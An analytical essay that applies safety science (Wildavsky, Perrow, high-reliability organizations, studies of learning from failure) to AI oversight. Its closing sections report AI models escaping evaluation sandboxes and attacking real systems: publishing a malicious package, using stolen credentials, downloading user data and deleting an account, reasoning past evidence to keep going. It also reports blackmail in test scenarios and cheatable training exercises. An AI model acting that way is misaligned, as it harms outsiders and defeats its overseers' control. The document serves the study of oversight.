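In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that safety grows out of small, survivable errors. He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation tries to prevent harm. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, gives the example of a government that forbids a drug until its makers have proved it safe. Resilience, which Wildavsky usually preferred, means learning from error "how to bounce back in better shape". This is very close to gain from experience, although Taleb's essay, 23 years later, used "resilience"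 to mean staying the same.

*When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, explains the process. Many people try things on a small scale, and some fail badly. Their mistakes expose dangers before society as a whole commits to a response. A central authority that forbids the attempts also prevents people from learning about these dangers.

For this to work, each error has to be small and somebody has to notice it. Suppose the invented company wants its agents to make payments. It could start with 100 customers and a limit of $50 each, so it would lose at most $5,000. It could instead give one agent access to an account holding $5 million, where the first error might empty the account. The capped trial would probably teach the company more while risking a thousandth as much money. But the people harmed by an error may not be the ones who learn from it, so the company should also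 refund any customer who loses money.

Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, but he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large harms. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, so people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. High-reliability organizations believe they are in this situation, so Wildavsky's general preference is not an argument against them.

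He held to his view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In a letter, *Trial Without Error*, he wrote that such accidents show that risk is part of life. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a plant's operators should learn about meltdowns from accidents or from simulators.

### Information about failure without variation in outcomes

Taleb agrees with Wildavsky that small errors are informative and that a long calm can hide danger. Rochlin and colleagues also agree that calm can hide danger, because they think stability and routine make an organization complacent. They think constant turnover helps aircraft carriers because newcomers question how things are done.

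Taleb also has something in common with the carrier crews, since he recommends reserves and counts a system as antifragile only if its left tail is short.

The disagreement is over variation in outcomes. Officers on an aircraft carrier vary the drills and rotate the people to learn about every way a landing could fail, but they want every landing to end the same way. An unusually smooth landing does not make up for a crash, so the crew gains nothing from more varied results. Wildavsky would let the results vary as long as the losses stayed small, and Taleb's example of venture capital depends on such variation.

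An oversight team can learn about failures without suffering their consequences in the same way. In a normal week, the invented monitor misses ten harmful sessions, and the team finds out about four. If engineers run 200 fake harmful sessions through an isolated copy of the monitor, at the same 10% miss rate, the copy misses 20. The engineers know about all 20 because they wrote the sessions. The team then has five times as many misses to study as it gets from real sessions, and none of them harmed a customer.

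However, engineers can only write attacks they can imagine, and one of the four real misses might be of a kind nobody had considered. The team therefore has to study each real miss closely, but it has no reason to want more of them.

### Perrow's normal accidents and Sagan's near misses

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even good organization cannot prevent every accident in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In such a system, parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee (interactive complexity), and trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand and stop it (tight coupling). At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, so the operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause accidents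 themselves.

La Porte and Roberts replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet seldom have serious accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both sides misjudged the systems they discussed. Perrow's chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, but mining and oil refining, which he rated as simpler or more loosely coupled, have worse records. Perrow admitted that he might have partly inferred coupling from how often accidents happened, which would make his argument circular.

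Leveson and colleagues also deny that air traffic control is tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and required enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time. If this is right, air traffic control shows that engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system, though it does not refute Perrow. The invented company could hold each agent's payment for an hour so a reviewer has time to cancel it. This might prevent more harm than adding a second monitor. Leveson and colleagues say removing a hazard usually costs less and works better than adding backups.

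In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented alarming near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues observe that readers could take his cases as proof of extraordinary luck or of strong defences. They note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, but that record hardly settles the matter. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1% each year, 60 years without one would still have been slightly more likely than not, at about 55%. The record of a million engine settings on the Enterprise is much stronger evidence, because a crew that often made fatal errors would have lost aircraft.

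An AI oversight team can measure within weeks how often it misses common harms, but it would learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from years without one.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues' most important objection is that this research equates reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a normal vibration signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would indicate landing, so the software shut down the engines too early.

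The same could happen in the invented company. One agent copies customer files into a shared folder, and another publishes everything in that folder. Both actions are permitted. The monitor correctly classifies each session as harmless on its own, and the reviewers check every alarm they receive. The customers' data still ends up on the internet, even though the agents, the monitor and the reviewers all performed reliably. Checking each session more carefully would not help, because the harm comes from how the agents' permissions combine, and somebody has to examine that.

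Leveson and colleagues raise a similar doubt about giving authority to people on the front line. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can safely stop a landing because the aircraft can nearly always fly around and try again. The sailor's decision can only move the aircraft towards a safe state. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft dangerously close to others taking off from a crossing runway, which the pilots flying around could not have known about.

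Oversight teams should therefore find out in advance where stopping is safe. Pausing an agent that is drafting emails does little harm, but pausing one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might leave doctors unable to use either copy. Engineers would first have to design the move so that a reviewer could safely halt it at any point. Teams should be more cautious about letting reviewers approve risky actions than about letting them stop such actions, because a reviewer may lack information about the rest of the system.

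### Organizations chosen for their success

The Berkeley researchers chose organizations for their good safety records, so it is hard to know whether the practices they found caused the success. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 10% chance of a serious accident every year. After 20 years, about 120 would have clean records by luck alone. A researcher who visited only those 120 might find that they all held daily safety meetings, without learning that the other 880 did too.

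Luck cannot easily explain the carriers' engine settings, but the researchers may still have credited the wrong cause. Leveson and colleagues point to several advantages that most organizations lack. La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organizations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, and that their technical processes are relatively stable. The researchers also watched carriers in peacetime, when safety was easy to put first because an officer could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime, or in a company with competitors, safety has to be weighed against other goals.

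The researchers also studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that flight operations do not necessarily represent a whole carrier, whose crew must also navigate, handle weapons and house thousands of people. The Enterprise, for example, ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time its flight deck reached 250,000 landings. The grounding may have happened partly because the ship was in an exercise that combined two difficult ones.

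The fieldwork is still a good source of practices to try, though it is weaker evidence that they will work elsewhere. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* also credits it with giving new energy to the study of normal operations, which accident investigators see only after something has gone wrong.

### What carries over to AI developers

Speed of change is the more familiar obstacle. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in some 75 years of carrier aviation, so a lesson about landing jets stayed useful for a long time. If a company replaces the model behind its agents every few months, last year's lessons may no longer apply. The company could treat each new model as carriers treat a new crew, starting with a few low-risk sessions and adding more as the model passes its checks.

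The other obstacle is new because an AI system with test awareness, unlike a jet, may behave better when it detects that someone is watching. Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 of the company's 10,000 weekly sessions. At the usual rate of 1%, they should find ten harmful ones. If the agents can recognize an audit and behave well during it, the reviewers find none, and a team preoccupied with failure has no failures to study. The company could reduce this problem by choosing sessions at random after they have ended, when the agents can no longer react, but this works only for harm that leaves a trace in the records.

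*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that AI is too novel for traditional safety science. Its argument is persuasive for organizations, since a rushed team that punishes bad news will miss warnings whatever it builds. It is less convincing for test awareness, where a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. The paper cites the engineers who keep large websites running as proof that software is not exceptional, but a failing server does not change its behavior because an engineer is inspecting it.

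An internal critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. In experiments, assigning someone to play devil's advocate has had limited effects when the others regard the criticism as a formality. A sailor on an aircraft carrier who can stop flights without punishment has protection and influence, while an AI safety researcher who is allowed to write a critical report but cannot delay a release has much less influence.

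Other work also draws on this research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares the norms it proposes for researchers with Weick and Sutcliffe's principles. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults before they cause incidents, as well as whether it has safety policies. An auditor could begin by asking the invented company for its last ten near misses, since a team with none to show probably hasn't been looking for them.

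*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Normalization of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, means that people come to accept an unsafe practice because nothing bad has happened yet. At NASA, each safe return with damaged O-rings made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually those who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The paper argues that AI companies face the same pressures, and recommends that a company expand a model's use only when it has positive evidence of safety.

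They chose three famous disasters as their cases, just as the Berkeley group chose successes. They acknowledge that the cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that what they observe at AI companies, including repeated revisions of safety policies, could equally reflect healthy learning.

One suggested way to tell learning from drift is to check whether a company's policies change after new safety information or after competitive events. Suppose the invented company stops reviewing small payments. This looks like learning if its monitor has just caught every fake fraud in a three-month test, and like drift if a rival has just launched a faster agent. The check is promising but could easily give the wrong answer, because both events could happen in the same month and the company would mention only the test.

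A company can make drift harder by deciding in advance how much failure it will accept. Kroll and colleagues describe the "error budget" that website engineers use. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month without breaking that promise. If it is down for longer, the engineers can delay new features, and managers who overrule them have to go through a formal review. An error budget would suit the monitor's downtime, provided the agents stop whenever the monitor does, but not the deletion of hospital records, because even one loss could be too many.

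## Whether organizations become safer after accidents and near misses

Commercial aviation is Taleb's favourite example of an industry that gains from disaster. In an essay that Farnam Street quotes, he writes that air travel gets safer after every crash because investigators find the cause and the industry removes it. Pearson, in published notes on *Antifragile*, records Taleb's contrast with finance, where each bank crash makes the next one more likely. Taleb attributes the difference to airlines' errors being small and independent of one another. A crash destroys one aircraft, and the people who run the others can learn from it.

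In *ANTIFRAGILE 2014*, a note on a conference paper, Verhulst (2014) ranks systems by how well they cope with trouble and cites aviation as an existing antifragile system. He counts the independent regulator as part of that system. The claim would make little sense otherwise, because the crashed aircraft does not improve and its airline may go bankrupt.

### How much of aviation's safety comes from crashes

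Flying has become safer. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) lists accident rates for eleven large US airlines from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s, and all eleven fell. American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86. Most of these accidents killed nobody, since the official definition includes any serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, reported 2.56 accidents per million departures for scheduled flights worldwide in 2024, up from 1.87 in 2023. One year's increase does not reverse a decline that took decades, but it is some evidence against the claim that every crash makes flying safer.

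The long decline could have happened even if nobody had learned from crashes. Airlines replaced piston engines with jets, which break down less often, largely because jets were faster and cheaper to run. Other improvements followed a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet preparing to land near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. US regulators soon required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. That improvement combined technology, regulation and a lesson from a crash, so nobody can divide the decline neatly among the three.

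### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX falsely indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Flight-control software that relied on this one sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that was moving the tail, and they landed safely in Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log left out the most alarming part of the flight. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, had the same fault and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

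Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for switching off the motor. In December its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the design didn't change. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the original software pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines flight after another false sensor reading, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the model. It returned to service in the United States in late 2020 with software that compares readings from two sensors.

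The phrase "safer after every crash" poorly describes the 737 MAX during the 19 weeks between the crashes. The instructions to pilots may have reduced the risk of each flight, but Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the same fault, which exposed more passengers to it. Taleb's assumption that errors are independent also failed, because all these aircraft had the same software. An oversight system could fail in the same way if a hundred companies used copies of one monitor, because an attack that got past one copy would get past the others until somebody repaired them all.

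Taleb's defenders could reply that he means the long run, and that the redesign did remove the fault. This is reasonable, but the claim then needs a time limit. Without one, the claim would be compatible with any number of similar crashes, as long as the industry eventually learned something.

### What researchers found in airlines, railroads and rocket launches

Comparing organizations gives better evidence than a single industry's falling accident rate, because new technology and rules reach many organizations at about the same time. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. They used regression to estimate how an airline's current rate of accidents and incidents varied with the number it had in the previous three years, after accounting for its size, age and profits, the severity of its accidents and incidents,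 and the experience of the whole industry.

They found that airlines with more recent events did have lower rates afterwards, but the effect was small. Each event in the previous year went with a reduction of 0.041 events per 100,000 departures, when the average rate was about 4. The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety by

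H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. A typical increase in the variety of causes across an airline's events (one standard deviation) went with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The same-sized increase in the number of events went with only 0.2 fewer. Once the researchers included this measure of variety, they could no longer detect an effect of the number.

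One airline executive described how varied errors might help an organization learn. A pilot at his airline took off without removing ice from the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines. Both errors, though seemingly unrelated, came from people hurrying to meet the airline's goal of on-time departures. If both had been icing accidents, managers might simply have blamed the pilots. If the finding carries over to AI, an oversight team would learn more from four different kinds of miss than from four similar ones. The team could produce that variety in tests.

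The benefit did not extend to the largest airlines. Their rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, which could reflect shared lessons, better technology or stricter rules. More errors of one type did not lead to fewer of that type later, except in accidents with a single cause.

Railroads learned less from their own accidents and more from other railroads' accidents when their accident rate was far from the rate they aimed for (their aspiration level). Dahlin and Baum (2007) report this in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, which analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They suggest that managers close to their target tend to adjust what they already do, while those far from it search more widely for solutions.

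Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Their regression estimated the chance of failure from each organization's earlier successes and failures. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again. After a year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If these rates stayed constant, after five years they would still have 56% of the knowledge from a failure but less than 1% of that from a success.

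### Learning that appears in random data

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a serious problem with this kind of evidence. Many researchers estimate the chance of failure from an organization's running totals of successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to 1,000 sets of random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier outcomes. Most of the sets gave a statistically significant result, although only about 5% should have. Past failures appeared to make later ones less likely, even though no learning was possible.

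To see why, suppose someone groups a long run of attempts by how many failures came before each one. Each group contains any successes since the last failure, followed by the next failure. The failure therefore comes after the most successes in its group, so past successes seem to make failure more likely. The real chance of failure never changes, so the regression offsets this false increase in risk by making past failures seem to reduce risk.

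Bennett and Snyder then examined US liver transplants. With the usual method, each earlier death at a hospital seemed to reduce the next patient's risk of dying within a day, which averaged about 1.2%, by 0.17 percentage points. But the method produced a larger reduction, 0.35 points, in random data. They then ran a test less prone to this error on more than 111,000 transplants, looking only at whether the previous patient had died. After a death, the next patient's risk was 0.74 points higher. They also found no improvement over the following ten operations, but these took only about three months at the average pace, so the test would have missed a reform that took a year.

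Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railroad and rocket studies among those with similar methods, but do not claim to have refuted any of them. Their criticism applies most strongly to the rocket study, because it used running totals of both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only events from the last three years, which is closer to the method Bennett and Snyder recommend. A 2013 study of heart surgeons by Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino is harder to attribute to the use of running totals, because it used them too and still found the opposite result, with surgeons doing better after their own successes and worse after their own failures.

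Organizations can learn from failure, but the evidence that they usually do is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Even a real drop in accidents after a bad year may be partly a return to the average rate rather than a result of learning.

### Five conditions for learning from a failure

An organization learns from a failure when its people notice it, investigate it, share the lesson, act on it and remember it. If any of these steps is missing, the organization suffers the failure and gains little from it.

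Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one experiment, they compared the decisions of two groups that saw the same data about failures, only one of which also read about a near miss. They distinguish the risk that people feel from the risk they would calculate. Suppose backups exist only half the time, and an agent at the invented company deletes a customer's database on a day when there is one. The chance that the next deletion causes a permanent loss is still 50%, but a manager who remembers the easy recovery may worry less about it.

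How people interpret a near miss can change what they do next. Later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, which the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened made people more careful.

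Airlines show the same pattern. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, compared each US airline with its own record in other years, using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that the near miss had to fit a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before. An oversight team would have the most trouble learning from new kinds of near miss, which are the ones it most needs to notice.

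A Southwest Airlines crash in 2000 illustrates the danger. The pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence at the end and stopped near a petrol station. Similar approaches had ended safely before, so this was normalization of deviance, like the acceptance of damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster. Madsen advises airlines to look for other such events they have come to accept, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016).

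Even a careful count of near misses can mislead. Researchers counted how often taxiing aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision at four US airports during one month. Atlanta had 21 near misses and Memphis had five. But Atlanta had over 250,000 encounters between aircraft and Memphis about 16,000, so the rate per encounter was more than three times as high at Memphis. According to Georgetown University, people could also read a high number as a sign of either danger or skill at working close together. A monitor's near misses are ambiguous in the same way, and only investigating individual cases can show which reading is right.

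People often hide failures for fear of blame. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of the failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organizations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy.

Whether organizations investigate an event depends too much on how it ended. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. Foam broke off again when Columbia launched in January 2003, and seven astronauts died. Investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports Desai's explanation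 that people considered the Atlantis flight a success and the Columbia flight a failure. An investigation of the same quality after the Atlantis flight might have saved Columbia's crew.

Lessons also have to reach other organizations. Six weeks before the TWA crash in 1974, a United Airlines crew made the same early descent on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry in 1976. Rocket companies have had similar trouble. According to The Space Review's *All things old are new again*, some causes of the first failures of SpaceX's Falcon 1 resembled those of launch failures decades earlier.

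Independent investigators can help organizations learn from accidents. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* describes four ways railroads do this. They can analyse their own accidents, copy what other railroads do after theirs, follow an outside agency's recommendations about a particular accident, or obey new rules based on patterns across many accidents. Competitors have little reason to publish their embarrassing mistakes, so AI companies that relied only on copying one another would miss many lessons.

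Sharing a lesson improves safety only if someone acts on it. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough. By the end of 2018, engineers and regulators knew which software on the 737 MAX had to change, but the aircraft kept carrying passengers without the repair. An oversight team that finds a dangerous weakness in its monitor should be able to restrict the agents until it has fixed the weakness.

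### How organizations forget

Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that organizations repeatedly learn and forget. They developed this theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters, which happened 17 years apart, and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent new warning to its label.

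After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles about clinical trials. The researchers interpret this as a move from innovation to safety. The effect faded, and the companies returned to other goals until another error occurred. Staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without errors can all make organizations forget what they learned.

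This study measured companies' attention and did not show that patients became safer. A company that has just lost a profitable drug might also file fewer patents because it has less money. But the pattern fits what happened at NASA. According to a 2004 SpaceRef article, people had already learned every lesson of the Columbia accident from earlier disasters, including the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963 and the Apollo 1 fire in 1967.

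Aircraft carriers stay safe despite rapid crew turnover, perhaps because written rules and drills preserve lessons when the people who learned them leave. The invented company could do the same by turning each confirmed miss into a permanent automated test that every new version of the monitor must pass.

A company can lose most of its lessons over five steps even when each step usually works. If it completes each step for 80% of the failures that reach that step, only about a third of its failures produce a lasting lesson. If it discovers only four of its monitor's ten weekly misses, as in the earlier example, the share drops to about one in six. Discovering eight misses instead of four would double the number of lessons without any additional failures.

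### Why a learning effect does not justify more failures

Like the review team's surge, an accident has a net benefit only if it prevents more harm later than it causes now. We can estimate this roughly from Haunschild and Sullivan's figures if we assume that past events caused the improvement. One event reduces an airline's event rate by 0.041 per 100,000 departures in the next year. The researchers gave older events less weight, so the reduction is two-thirds as large in the second year and one-third as large in the third, for a total of about 0.08. For one event to prevent another over those three years, the airline would need about 1.2 million departures a year, or more than 3,300 a day, and a smaller airline would suffer more events than it prevented.

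The calculation leaves out what other airlines learn, which could make an accident more valuable to the industry. But those benefits would go to people other than those hurt. The calculation also treats all events as equally harmful, so it would be badly wrong if a fatal crash prevented only a few minor injuries.

The average effect of failures is also a poor guide to what an organization would learn from one more. It may learn the most important lessons early, and the airline data suggest that repeated errors of the same type add little. A company that has investigated 20 similar attacks might learn from the next one only that it never fixed the weakness. Desai found that organizations learn from failure, but he does not recommend seeking it out, according to the University of Colorado Denver. He advises them to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for large ones.

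The Moon race shows that engineers can learn without losing rockets, and that losing rockets may not teach them enough. According to R&D World, NASA's Saturn V had 13 successful launches in a row after methodical ground tests. The Soviet N1 failed on all four of its launches, each time for a different reason. A variety of causes seems to help airlines learn, but the N1's builders had never fired the complete first stage on the ground, so they had to discover its faults in flight.

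## What tests, attacks and incidents do to AI oversight

AI developers can rehearse failures far more cheaply than rocket engineers can. They can attack an isolated copy of a monitor, repair the weakness they find and repeat the attack the next day. This repair loop has four steps: detection, diagnosis, repair and retest. In 2026, several developers had to follow these steps for real failures when their models broke into other organizations' computers during safety tests.

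Researchers have used rounds of attack and repair for years. Jin and Lee cite two early cases, Adversarial NLI (2020) and Dynabench (2021). NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each round of Adversarial NLI, people wrote examples that the current model got wrong. Researchers added these examples to the training data and began the next round with a stronger model. Dynabench offered a similar procedure on an online platform. Jin and Lee consider such projects only a partial form of antifragility. The projects also had an advantage that oversight usually lacks, because the person who wrote each example knew the right answer and every mistake was therefore detected immediately.

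An AI model can pass a test it once failed and still have other weaknesses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that leading AI models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company later announced that it had completely removed this behaviour from its newer models. Follow-up research published by Anthropic describes four other kinds of failure, including altering records and hiding a change to software, and passing the blackmail test is little evidence that a model avoids them.

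### How models reached real systems during tests

Developers measure a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it from reaching anything else. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking so they can measure what the model can do.

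On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they broke in autonomously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told the New York City Council that the agents had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done (Gioino, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, 2026).

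OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and in September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident:

- Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
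- An internal research model gained access to one outside system. It stopped its attack after recognizing that the environment was real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice machine unreachable and tried eight times to give up. A fault in the test software kept the task running, and the model went on to enter outside systems.

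The same outside partner built all four exercises. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people beyond the limits of their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

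The cluster of reports makes the problem look more sudden than it was. Anthropic searched for break-ins because OpenAI had reported one, and the oldest of Anthropic's four cases dated from January.

### One incident from detection to retest

The Mythos 5 incident shows how a lesson can be lost at every step of the loop. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found the incident in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests.

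That search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to do it missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the January incident in it. If someone had read the transcript of that incident in January, Anthropic could have checked its partner's exercises before the other three incidents happened.

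The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but the scan excluded the other 98% of transcripts, so the search would have missed any break-in that left none of the signs it checked for.

Anthropic's initial diagnosis was also wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning text, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. A team that accepted this diagnosis would repair the sandbox without changing the model.

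In September Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript after changing the evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single outputs without the earlier transcript were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which they call biased reasoning, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

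The explanation for Opus 4.7 is different, because its reasoning stated plainly that the target was a real company. It acted against the target in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was years old hardly changed this (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. More realistic evidence would have done little to stop either model, but clearly stating what Opus 4.7 was allowed to do would probably have stopped it.

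Anthropic's rules for outside testers already reflected this by the end of August. They require testers to give the model instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. Before a test, testers must also confirm that the sandbox has no open connection and that the exercise can be solved, because models facing an impossible task tend to try other ways to finish it. Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

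The model's training also needed fixing, and Anthropic had already developed part of the fix but left it out of the released model. The company had created exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. Anthropic released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

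Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its tests had been too noisy to show the exercises' safety benefit, so the company gave up that benefit for a visible gain in usability.

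Automated checks flagged flawed training exercises, including some that a model could pass by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. As a result, those exercises stayed in training longer than they should have.

### What the retests measured

Anthropic's researchers built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight models through them. One simulation was an exercise that could be solved only outside the permitted area. It measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Another used ordinary programming tasks that required a model to test or cross the sandbox's boundary.

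| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the rate of harmful actions fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. This was only a recovery, because Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had all scored below 30%. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and the newer models returned to roughly the earlier level. The sandbox results look more like a gain, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than every older model.

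The improvement also depended on the situation. When researchers reran single decisions from the original transcripts, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never at the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript. Mythos 5.1 declined in most reruns of both decisions.

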